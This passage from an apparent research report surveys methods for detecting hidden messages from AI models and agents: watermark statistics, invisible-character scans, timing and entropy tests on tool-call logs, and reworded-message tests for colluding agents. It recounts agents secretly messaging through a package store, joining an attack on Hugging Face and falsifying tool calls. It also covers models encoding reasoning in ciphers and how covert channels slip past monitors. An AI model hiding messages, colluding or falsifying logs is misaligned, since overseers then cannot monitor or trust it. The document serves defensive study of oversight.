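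The same experiment tested Binoculars, a detector that uses a ratio of perplexities. Its accuracy was 50.3%, no better than guessing, and its AUC was 0.217. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the score separated the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Reversing the score would have given an AUC of 0.783.

All these methods test whether a machine wrote the text, which a warden who watches an AI model already knows. A spectrum could still reveal a payload that affected, say, every tenth token, because the extra surprisal would produce a peak. An encrypted payload spread over all the tokens would only raise the floor, as in the grey square.

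No published study seems to have searched the spectrum of surprisal for payloads. Fleshman came closest. One of his detectors measured autocorrelation, which here means whether unusual token choices tended to recur at intervals of 1 to 12 tokens. Autocorrelation contains the same information as a power spectrum if it covers every interval. The detector found nothing in the text his scheme produced.

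### Testing for a known message

A tester who already knows the message can use much simpler statistics. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three language models to hide short messages in 7,200 answers to unrelated requests, using one of six encoding rules. A program that was given each message then checked whether it could reconstruct it from features such as word lengths and first letters.

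In 706 answers, the program found the message in a pattern that the rule had not specified. Of these, 675 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, 23 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 from GPT-5.4 mini. In some answers, odd and even word lengths stood for ones and zeros. For example, words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard code for the letter "s".

Such matches are unlikely to occur by chance. A two-letter message has 16 bits in this code, so a random sequence of word lengths would match it about once in 65,536 tries. When Tailor and colleagues paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, the program found no matches, which puts the false-positive rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. However, they added some checks only after seeing patterns in the texts, and the program would miss any pattern that nobody had thought to check for.

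Language models were much less reliable at reading the messages. The researchers gave three models the same 158 texts with messages encoded in the word lengths, and told them the encoding rule. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. All three could read nearly every message when the encoded string appeared openly in the text, so the difficulty was mainly in detecting and extracting the pattern. A developer who uses one language model to monitor another may therefore miss a payload that a few lines of code would find.

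A blind tester could run the same checks and look for readable words in the results. This would fail if the sender had encrypted the message first, because the correct decoding would then look as random as the wrong ones.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

A tester checking for a watermark knows a secret pattern rather than a message. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one before each token. The green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and the generator slightly favours green tokens. The detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists, then counts the green tokens, g, among the text's T tokens.

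A writer who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens only by chance, which makes the count easy to judge:

1. Each token is green with probability γ, so the expected count is γT.
2. Each token contributes a variance of γ(1 − γ). If the tokens are independent, the variances add up to Tγ(1 − γ), and the standard deviation is the square root of that.
3. The number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value is

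z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens, and the green list holds half the vocabulary. The expected count for unmarked text is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Assuming a bell curve, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Longer texts need a much smaller surplus. The table shows the share of green tokens required for a z of 4 when γ is 0.5.

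| Tokens in the text | Green tokens required |
|---|---|
| 50 | 78% |
| 200 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 53% |

Repetition can mislead the detector, because a phrase that appears ten times contributes the same green tokens ten times, and they are not independent. The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation or standard computer code. Editing gradually removes the watermark. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens at random, the surplus of 30 falls to about 15 or less, and z falls to 2.1 or less. About one in 60 unmarked texts has a z of at least 2.1.

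### Finding a watermark without the key

Someone who guesses the green lists will get a z-score near zero on average. Counting words in a single text doesn't help much either, because the lists change with the preceding text. A word such as "late" is favoured in some places and disfavoured in others, so its overall frequency hardly changes.

An outsider who can query the model has a better chance of detecting a watermark. Suppose that, without a watermark, a model would choose "late" over "delayed" half the time after either of two opening words. With a watermark, it might choose "late" 65% of the time after one opening and 35% after the other. If the tester asks 200 times with each, the expected difference of 30 percentage points is six times its standard error. One ordinary text could not reveal this, because it contains each combination of words only a few times. The tester must also choose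 openings that would not normally affect the choice, or an ordinary effect of context will look like a watermark.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) develops statistical tests that don't need the key for seven variants from three families of watermarks. One family uses lists like those above. Another draws its randomness from a fixed sequence, which can make a model repeat answers too often. If the sequence has 256 equally likely starting points and each always leads to the same answer, asking one question 100 times should produce about 19 pairs of identical answers, even if the model would almost never repeat an answer without the watermark. The third family stores earlier contexts and doesn't mark them again, so a model's behaviour may change when a tester repeats a question.

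These tests can show that a model uses a watermark and which family the watermark belongs to, but not whether a particular text came from the model, which is checked with the watermark's key.

Commercial providers disclose little that would help outsiders test for their watermarks. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks all text from models released after 2 August 2026, using a method based on Google's SynthID-Text. Users cannot opt out. The company says the mark survives light edits but not a complete rewrite. It has offered its detection tool only to eligible organisations, in a private preview. It has not disclosed how much preceding text the method uses, how many keys there are, or when it skips the mark.

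Outsiders had one chance to make a before-and-after comparison. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's support table listed no text watermark for the older models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, but by 8 November it listed one for both. The audit in *Watermark Claims Under Test* used this change. A difference in the models' text between the two dates might not come from the watermark, though, because Anthropic did not say whether it had changed anything else about how it runs these models.

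### Characters that do not display

The easiest payloads to find in text are those hidden in invisible characters. Computers store each character as a number, its Unicode code point. An ordinary space is U+0020. A narrow no-break space, U+202F, looks almost the same, and a zero-width space, U+200B, takes up no room. A short program can list every code point in a text and flag the unexpected ones.

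A test for invisible characters still needs a reference distribution, because ordinary text contains them too. Persian uses one inside many words to stop letters from joining, and some emoji are several symbols joined by a different invisible character. A scanner that flags every invisible character would constantly raise false alarms.

Unicode normalisation replaces variants of a character with a standard form. The NFKC form turns the narrow no-break space into an ordinary space, which erases anything hidden in the choice between them. But it leaves zero-width spaces in place and doesn't replace a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a" it resembles. A tester should scan the text before normalising it, since normalisation can destroy the evidence. Someone who wants to block hidden messages has to remove zero-width characters and check for lookalike letters separately.

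Language models can notice invisible characters too. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025), all six models tested recognised that a text carried an invisible mark from a program called StegCloak, and that the original did not. None could read the mark when told only which program had made it. When given the program's source code, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes recovered the hidden text, "Secret Message". Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered with some version of "Hello" or "Hello World" in seven cases, so a model's claim to have decoded a message needs checking.

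In 2025, Rumi Technologies found unusual spaces in text from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Finding such characters does not show that they hide information. A model might put a narrow no-break space between every number and its unit, as in "10 km", and nowhere else. Anyone could then predict the unusual spaces from the visible words, so they would carry no hidden information. If the choice between an ordinary space and a narrow no-break space were unrelated to the words, a text with 200 spaces could hide up to 200 bits.

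A tester could check this by collecting many answers that contain the same phrase and seeing whether the spaces in it vary. If the spaces never vary, they are more likely to be a typographic habit, which would fit OpenAI's explanation that they are a quirk of training. The habit could still help identify the model that wrote a text, until someone replaced the spaces.

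## Agent action logs: timing, order and tool calls

A log of an agent's actions, unlike a text, records when each action happened. This makes it partly a signal in time, like a sound recording, and network-security researchers have long searched such signals for hidden messages. Their tests detected several known covert channels in every sample, but the tests need hundreds or thousands of comparable events, more than many agent logs may contain.

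### What a log contains

A log is a sequence of actions, each with a time, a name and arguments. An agent that repairs a program might produce this one:

| Time | Action | Argument | Delay until next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Read file | parser.py | 1.1 s |
| 1.1 s | Read file | test_parser.py | 3.2 s |
| 4.3 s | Search | "date format" | 0.9 s |
| 5.2 s | Run tests | all | 12.7 s |
| 17.9 s | Edit file | parser.py | – |

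The last column is a sequence of numbers, so a tester can compute its histogram or spectrum, as with a row of pixels. The actions, such as "search" and "read file", are categories with no numerical scale, so they need other methods.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list four places where an agent could hide information even if its system allows only approved calls: the time between calls, the length of an output, the choice of whether to make a call, and the choice between equally good wordings. Ghanem, cited earlier on colluding agents, adds the order of the calls and of the fields in their arguments. If an agent could read five files equally well in any order, its choice among the 120 possible orders can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits.

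An agent chooses the order and wording of its tool calls but has only loose control over their timing, because other software runs the model and the tools. The agent can do little more than lengthen delays by waiting or doing extra work.

### Messages in the gaps between packets

A covert timing channel carries information in the timing of events. On the internet, the events are usually packets, the small units in which computers send data. Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005), in *Detection of Covert Channel Encoding in Network Packet Delays*, compare the simplest version to Morse code, with a short gap between packets for a 0 and a long gap for a 1. The packets can have ordinary contents, and the receiver only has to be somewhere on their route.

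Networks add their own delays, which blur the gaps between packets. Berk and colleagues sent packets with seven different gaps across 24 relays on a working day. Depending on the gap, 86% to 96% of the packets arrived within one narrow range. They calculated that a sender could convey about 2.14 bits per gap, compared with log₂ 7, or 2.81, on a perfect network.

They proposed looking for the mix of gaps that conveys the most information, on the assumption that a skilled sender would choose it. But several mixes may be equally good, and the best one changes with network traffic.

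### Four tests for unusual timing

Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, compared four tests that do not require a guess about the sender's code.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two distributions. For every delay x, it takes the share of delays up to x in the sample, S₁(x), and in ordinary traffic, S₂(x). The score is the largest difference:

KS = max |S₁(x) − S₂(x)|

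If 40% of ordinary delays are below 0.1 seconds, and 65% of those in the sample are, the score is at least 0.25.

The regularity test looks for traffic that is too steady. It divides the sample into sets of 100 delays, computes the standard deviation σ of each set, and measures how much these values differ:

regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ, over all pairs of sets with i < j

Ordinary traffic has busy and quiet spells, so it usually scores high. A program that uses the same code throughout should score low.

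The entropy test sorts delays into 65,536 bins, with widths set so that each bin would hold an equal share of ordinary delays. The score, EN, is the entropy of the bins, −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is a bin's share of the sample. EN is highest when the delays are spread evenly across the bins, so traffic that departs from the ordinary distribution scores lower, even if it departs only slightly in many places.

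The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and entropy tests would give the same score if someone shuffled the delays. Corrected conditional entropy, which medical researchers had used on heart and brain signals, depends on their order. It uses only five bins and measures how hard it is to predict the next bin from the m − 1 bins before it:

CCE(m) = EN(m) − EN(m − 1) + u(m) · EN(1)

EN(m) is the entropy of runs of m bins, and u(m) is the share of those runs that occur only once in the sample. The final score is the lowest CCE for any m. An unusually low score means the delays are too predictable, and an unusually high one means they lack the patterns of ordinary traffic.

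For a small example with two bins, suppose an agent alternates between reading a file, which is quick, and running tests, which is slow. With S for a short delay and L for a long one, its log might be

S L S L S L S L

A sender who rearranged the same delays to convey a message might produce

S S S L S L L L

Each sequence has four short and four long delays, so EN(1) is 1 bit for both, and the entropy test cannot distinguish them. Treating each sequence as a loop keeps the arithmetic simple, because it then contains eight runs of any given length. The alternating log has only two kinds of pair, SL and LS, with four of each, so EN(2) is also 1 bit. CCE(2) is 1 − 1 = 0, because each delay determines the next.

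The rearranged log gives these values:

| Run length m | Runs in the sample | EN(m) | EN(m) − EN(m − 1) | u(m) | CCE(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 kinds, 4 of each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 kinds, 2 of each | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 kinds, 1 of each | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 kinds, 1 of each | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest value is 1 bit, the same as the entropy of a single delay, so earlier delays don't help predict the next one. The correction is necessary because, as the last row shows, there are so few delays that every run of three is unique and so determines what follows it. Without the correction, the rearranged log would look perfectly predictable.

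### Which channels the tests detected

Gianvecchio and Wang tried the tests on three published channels. The simplest sends a packet in a time slot for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The replay channel reuses delays recorded from real traffic, so the delays have normal lengths but occur in an abnormal order. The keystroke channel uses a device in a keyboard to delay keypresses, which lengthened the average gap between packets by 10 milliseconds, from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds.

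They ran each test on 100 samples of 2,000 packets from every channel, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of ordinary samples. The last column of the table comes from Gianvecchio and Wang's longer journal version, *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, which adds a channel that draws its delays from a statistical model of real traffic and refits the model every 100 packets.

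| Test | Simplest channel | Replay channel | Keystroke channel | Model-based channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% | 55% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% | 95% |

The simplest channel was easy to detect, even though its sender switched between slots of 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds to avoid a regular spacing. All the delays were still multiples of 20 milliseconds. Such evenly spaced values would also produce a peak in the spectrum of the delay histogram, as the evenly spaced peaks in generated music do.

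The regularity test missed half of these samples because ordinary traffic varies so much. If the standard deviation is 0.001 seconds in one set of delays and 1 second in another, the relative difference is 999, and a single such set is enough to make a steady channel look normal.

Only corrected conditional entropy detected the replay channel. In ordinary web traffic, short delays tend to come in bursts, and the average score was 1.96. The replay channel destroyed this pattern and averaged 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.32 (log₂ 5).

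The same test missed the keystroke channel because its five bins are so wide that a 10-millisecond shift moves few delays from one bin to another. The entropy test's narrow bins picked up small changes throughout the distribution, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures only the largest difference.

A warden would therefore need both entropy tests, and two tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each can together produce a rate of up to 2%. The 1% is itself uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 100 ordinary samples, and the true rate could be about 5%.

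The 2007 paper's entropy threshold for the keystroke channel also appears to be wrong. The test flags scores of 21.20 or below, but ordinary traffic averaged 19.42, so it would have flagged most innocent samples. The scores cannot be plain entropies in bits either, since 65,536 bins allow at most 16 bits. The journal version's figures are more plausible, with a threshold of 8.84 and averages of 10.66 for ordinary traffic and 8.20 for the keystroke channel. Both versions report that the test detected every keystroke sample. If the journal's keystroke scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth would have exceeded the threshold and been missed, so their distribution must have been lopsided for that result to be right.

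### How many events a test needs

In the journal version, Gianvecchio and Wang repeated the two entropy tests on samples of 500 to 2,200 delays. Five hundred delays were enough to detect the simplest channel. Corrected conditional entropy needed about 700 to detect the replay channel reliably, and the entropy test needed at least 1,600 to detect the keystroke channel. For the model-based channel, the detection rate of corrected conditional entropy fell gradually from 100% with 2,200 delays to 27% with 500.

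An agent that makes 50 tool calls per task must complete about 40 tasks to produce 2,000 delays. But the delay after a test run is not comparable with the delay after a file read, so if only one call in ten is the kind the tester wants to examine, she needs about 400 tasks. Some agents run for days, however, and may produce enough events in one run.

Estimating an entropy rate also assumes that the delays come from a stationary process, one whose statistics stay the same over time. Gianvecchio and Wang warn that their estimates may be inaccurate for data that are not stationary. An agent may read files for an hour and then run tests for the next, which can change its delays. The delays also depend on how much text the model generates before each call, how busy the servers are and how large the files are.

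A tester could try to subtract these effects, as a denoising filter subtracts the visible scene from an image. She would predict each delay from the tool, the amount of text and the server load, then test the residuals. This would probably work better for a developer, who can measure the load, than for an outsider. If the load changes the delays by several seconds in ways she cannot predict, a deliberate shift of 10 milliseconds will be very hard to find. The receiver will have the same problem unless it has better timing information.

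Gianvecchio and Wang point out that entropy changes expose hidden messages when ordinary delays come from a complex process, but not when they come from a simple one whose delays are independent of each other. A sender can replay independent delays in any order without disturbing a pattern. They note that no practical test could then detect the replay channel, provided that the sender encrypts the message suitably. So if random server load causes most of the variation in an agent's delays, corrected conditional entropy may not detect a message hidden in their order.

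The test may be more useful for the order of actions, which is usually far from random. An agent typically reads a file before editing it and runs the code's tests afterwards. A tester could replace the five bins with kinds of action and ignore timing. She would have to group the tools into a few kinds, because 20 tools allow 8,000 sequences of three, too many to count reliably in 2,000 events. Her reference would have to come from similar tasks, since the usual order of actions differs between research and programming. She could collect it by replaying logged prompts.

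### A proposed detector for colluding agents

Ghanem's detector applies several of these ideas to groups of agents from different organisations. It combines five measurements of their messages, tool calls and timing.

The main one is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

X is an agent's action and Y is an outcome, such as the winner of an auction. Suppose a supplier's agent checks the price history before writing its bid in half the rounds and after writing it in the other half. If one rival wins whenever the check comes before the bid, and another wins whenever it comes after, the mutual information between the order and the winner is 1 bit. If the order and the winner are unrelated, it is zero. The detector estimates the mutual information across many repeated runs because a single run contains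 too few examples.

The second measurement shuffles the identities of the agents. If g is some statistic that links agents to outcomes, the detector recomputes it many times with the names randomly reassigned, then calculates

z = (g − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled values. A large z means that it matters which agent did what.

The remaining measurements cover how the wording of messages compares with a model of innocent messages, unusual entropy or repeating patterns in the timing, and the entropy of the tool calls and their arguments. A classifier combines all five measurements into one score.

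Innocent agents can also produce high values on the first two measurements. A supplier with low costs may both behave differently from its rivals and win more often. Comments from honest reviewers should help predict which papers get accepted. Ghanem assumes that mutual information is close to zero without collusion and that innocent agents are interchangeable, but neither assumption is likely to be exactly true in a real market.

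His threshold, which comes from control runs without an incentive to collude, could correct for some of this. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector sets the threshold so that about 1% of the control runs exceed it. This procedure, called conformal calibration, works for any distribution of scores. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 control runs. The control runs must also resemble the monitored ones in everything but the collusion, so a model update or a change in server load could invalidate the guarantee.

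The numbers in Ghanem's result tables are placeholders, so the paper gives no measured error rates for the detector. His comparison with three earlier collusion detectors lists none as fully tested with agents that use tools. He expects the hardest case to be an agent that chooses between true statements, such as whether to open a review with a strength or a weakness, because this leaves hardly any trace in word statistics, timing or tool calls.

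### Messages that nobody was reading

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators could find most of the messages with a simple text search.

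The agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board, writing messages in folder names. One agent called it a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning. But most of the messages were in heavily abbreviated English, with a common prefix that put them at the top of the list. The agents also posted files in encoded pieces, which a person could not read directly but a program could reassemble. METR decoded about three-quarters of those it identified.

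The channel was therefore unauthorised and unread, but its messages were not disguised. A search for the store's name followed by the prefix found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, METR concluded that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts were incomplete, the collection contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The search would have missed agents that communicated only in other ways, and METR did find a small amount of communication elsewhere.

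Heavy traffic from the agents, a very crude signal, had already exposed earlier misuse of the same system. It caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the old messages. It approved a restart of the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were communicating through the system again.

A statistical test would have needed a reference from before the misuse, because one built from the store's recent contents would have made misuse look normal. The store eventually contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million had the prefix used for messages. METR estimates that fewer than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use, and that most came from agents trying to cheat on their tasks.

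The transcripts would also have been poorly suited to a timing test because they had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates were good enough to show when the attack grew, but a test for shifts of 10 milliseconds would need much more precise records. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and each missing action merges the delays before and after it into one longer delay.

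METR found that agents had falsified at least one tool call in about 7% of the transcripts, so the log did not match what had run. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Every test in this section depends on an accurate log, so a developer should keep a separate record of actions that the agents cannot alter and compare it with the log.

The transcripts were also hard to review because many were millions of tokens long. METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. With that much material, simple checks may be more useful to a developer than a sensitive test for faint timing patterns. One such check is to list every place where two supposedly isolated agents can both read and write.

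### Fixed formats and batching

A developer can also reduce the capacity of hidden channels without detecting them. Zhao and colleagues propose an operating system for agents that collects outgoing requests and releases them in fixed time windows. It also pads outputs to standard sizes, restricts sensitive outputs to fixed templates, and limits how often an agent can make requests.

If the system releases requests only at fixed ten-second intervals, at most one at a time, their exact timing within each interval is lost, but the agent can still choose whether to make a request. That choice carries at most 1 bit per interval, or 8,640 bits a day, enough for about 1,080 characters of plain text. If the system released several requests together, it could sort them alphabetically to remove the information in their order.

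Batching delays a request that arrives at a random moment by five seconds on average, which adds about four minutes to a task with 50 calls. The limits on wording may be a bigger drawback, because an agent that can only fill in fixed fields cannot explain anything unexpected.

Ghanem notes that tools leave less room for hidden messages if they accept only structured arguments, remove extra spaces and convert equivalent inputs to one standard form. These rules can also make detection easier, because agents that aren't sending hidden messages have fewer ways to express the same request. Their logs then vary less, so smaller deviations stand out.

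Neither fixed formats nor batching closes every channel. In their conceptual design, Zhao and colleagues aim only to reduce the remaining channels to a low rate that a developer can monitor. Network researchers reached a similar view long before AI agents existed. Berk and colleagues describe earlier work that concluded covert channels can never be completely eliminated from high-security systems and offered guidelines for how much leakage to tolerate.

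## Tests that alter a message and watch who reacts

No design closes every hidden channel, and a careful sender can make a message look entirely normal. A warden may therefore do better to watch what happens after the message arrives, since a hidden message is useful only if somebody acts on it. The warden can give the same message to two agents, or two versions of it to one agent, and compare the reactions. Chu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they added noise to CycleGAN's maps.

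Such tests do not need a reference distribution of innocent messages, which Anwar and colleagues argue nobody can obtain for a language model's reasoning. They also avoid the detection ceiling, which limits only tests that examine outputs alone. Even a perfectly hidden message becomes detectable if it changes the receiver's behavior.

### Usable information

Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted weather forecast. Eve holds exactly the same message, but only Bob has the key, so only he knows whether to take an umbrella. Anwar and colleagues build on a measure of usable information, which depends on who is reading. It is the improvement in an agent's score on some task when the agent sees the message:

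I = U(with the message) − U(without the message)

U is the best average score that an agent with a given level of knowledge and computing power can achieve on a task. The tester chooses the task and how to score it, for example by the share of correct answers.

Unlike relative entropy, usable information can increase when someone processes a message. For example, contrast enhancement increased it for human viewers by bringing out the texture in CycleGAN's maps.

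The test compares two agents. The receiver is the suspect, which may know a code. The sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not. The steganographic gap is the difference in how much the message helps them:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Dividing by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

For example, both agents might have to say whether a coin landed on heads. Without the message, each is right half the time. With it, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 59%, so the message raises the receiver's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the sentinel's by 9. The gap is 36 points and the normalised gap is 36/45, or 0.8, which means the sentinel gained 80% less from the message than the receiver did.

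Hiding less protects a sender under the square root law, but not from this test. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, while a long payload unrelated to the tester's task produces none.

### Codewords for a coin

Anwar and colleagues tried the measure on language models that reason in writing before they answer. The same model is both sender and receiver, since it writes the reasoning and then reads it to reach an answer.

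In one experiment, a model had to work out how a coin ended up after a series of flips, given only how each result related to the others. The researchers trained three versions with reinforcement learning. One reasoned in plain words, and another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could use either "Sun" or "East" for heads, and either "Moon" or "West" for tails. The researchers then showed one version's reasoning to another and asked both for the answer.

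| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Four | Four | About 0 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

With four codewords, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 37 points for the sentinel with two codewords and by about 4 points for the sentinel with none.

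The sentinel lacked two of the receiver's codewords in both the second and fourth rows, but the gaps were very different. The sentinel in the second row could probably still follow the reasoning wherever "Sun" or "Moon" appeared. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a tester has to measure how much a sentinel understands rather than infer it from the size of the codebook.

To test a more realistic threat, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it solved programming problems and added a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input would activate. The sentinel had to find the secret input in the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models from the receiver's family could partly read its cipher. A developer who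 uses a sentinel closely related to the suspect model may therefore underestimate how much the suspect can hide from others.

### A cue that anyone can read

A model can pass on information indirectly without hiding it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was approved. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model's decisions were right about 90% of the time, whereas comparing only income with expenses would have been right 70% of the time.

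The untrained base model served as the sentinel. With the summaries, it predicted the decisions as well as the trained model did, with about 88% accuracy. It had done worse without them, so its accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points more than the trained model's. The normalised gap was −1.00, which makes this difference look large because the trained model itself gained only 11 points. The plain gap is safer to report when a message hardly helps the receiver.

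By this definition, the summaries contained no steganography because any capable reader could pick up the cue. They still led to decisions based on nationality, so a message with a gap of zero or below can still be harmful. Such a gap only means that an ordinary monitor could detect the problem if told what to look for. When the researchers asked the models to name the applicant's nationality instead, neither could do so from the summary.

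The open cue may also be only a first stage. According to Anwar and colleagues, the researchers who designed the loan task found that much longer training replaced the cue with a code that the base model could not read.

### When the gap can be measured

The method requires three conditions:

- The tester can intercept the message and replay it to both agents.
- She can measure their responses safely, without letting either agent do anything irreversible.
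- The message affects behaviour at once, within the period that she observes.

A model's written reasoning usually meets all three, because a developer can paste it into another model's prompt and run the answers in an isolated environment. Messages between long-running agents often don't meet them. If a message tells an agent to start copying data next month, both agents will behave normally today, so the gap will be zero.

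Even when these conditions hold, a tester can choose the wrong task. Anwar and colleagues showed this with Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet but leaves numerals unchanged. The sentinel could still use the numbers in enciphered reasoning to solve maths problems, so the gap on that task was near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to notice remarks about being evaluated, which the researchers had added to some of the reasoning. A warden who doesn't know what a model might be hiding would need a set of tasks, and could still leave out the relevant one.

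A weak sentinel causes the opposite error, because it may fail to use a message that contains no code, just as a beginner gets little from an expert's notes. In the coin experiment, sentinels that had to think longer worked out more of the codewords, and the gap shrank. So the gap depends partly on how hard the tester has tried to read the message. If the gap persists with several capable sentinels given plenty of time, a code is a more likely explanation.

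A model that recognised the test could also do badly on purpose to hide its advantage. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult, because a receiver that ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, and one that tried to match the sentinel would need to know how well the sentinel performs. A developer can keep that secret. But the model may not need an exact match, since guessing how well an ordinary model would do might let it shrink the gap enough to make the result unclear.

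### Does the partner act on the wording?

The gap shows what a receiver can extract when a tester asks, but not whether it uses the information in its own work. In October 2026, Denamganaï proposed a test for such use, called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi). It needs no separate task because it measures how the suspected receiver's normal actions change when someone rewords the message.

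Suppose two sellers have agreed that a message beginning with S means "hold your price" and one beginning with L means "lower it". One writes "Still a slow market today" and its partner holds. If a tester changes the message to "Little trading so far today", the ordinary meaning stays about the same, but the partner now lowers its price. A seller who doesn't know the code has no reason to react to the change.

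The test works on records of past runs:

1. Take a prompt that the partner received, including the speaker's message.
2. Have another model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Replay both versions to the partner's model several times, and record whether it lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
4. Do the same with an outsider. This is the same model with the same role and the same public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
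5. For each of the two, calculate the total variation between the actions that followed the original and those that followed the reworded version.
6. Subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

The score for one listener L is the average over many messages:

PL(L) = average of TV(actions after the original, actions after the rewording)

and

PoPLi = PL(partner) − PL(outsider)

Suppose the partner holds in all five replies to the original message, but holds in one and lowers in four after the rewording. The total variation is 0.8. Some of this could be chance, so the test also collects a second set of replies to the original. If the two sets of replies to the original differ by 0.2, subtracting that from 0.8 gives the partner a corrected result of 0.6. An outsider that reacts equally to both versions scores zero, so the PoPLi is 0.6.

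Denamganaï rewords messages instead of deleting them because a missing message is unusual, and an agent might react to its absence. Rewording also separates the form of a message from its content. A listener may respond to what a message openly states whether or not it can read the code, but only a listener that can read the code should respond to how the sentence begins.

### Five kinds of market

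Denamganaï tested the method in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by the same DeepSeek model. Each market lasted ten simulated hours, and each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. Each of the five conditions had ten markets, and the test sampled 40 messages for every row of the table below. A script chose the speaker's messages from eight short remarks, each of which had an S version and an L version.

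In the last condition, the speaker used the code and also stated an intention in plain words, which sometimes matched the code and sometimes contradicted it. The table lists these two cases separately, although both come from the same ten markets. The last column shows how many markets a monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged as collusive after reading every seller's messages.

| Condition | PoPLi | 95% interval | Markets flagged by the monitor |
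|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, open statement of intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, statement agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, statement contradicts | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi clearly separated the rows with a code from those without one. In the first run with the code, the partner scored 0.615 and the outsider 0.000. The outsider responded slightly to the speaker's openly stated intentions, which suggests that its low score was not simply due to ignoring the messages.

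The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged fewer markets with the code alone than with no collusion. Its alarms came from the other sellers, who had no script and talked openly about minimum prices. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, since a competition authority might well object to such talk, but the monitor never identified the pair that shared the code. A second monitor, which read only the speaker's messages, flagged none of the 50 markets. It could not tell the code from the neutral messages because the same script produced both.

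These results cover groups of ten markets and include no error rates for a single pair of agents. Each market produced only nine messages the test could use, so a warden who suspected one pair would need records from several markets. The full procedure, including control measurements, also required 46 replies for each sampled message.

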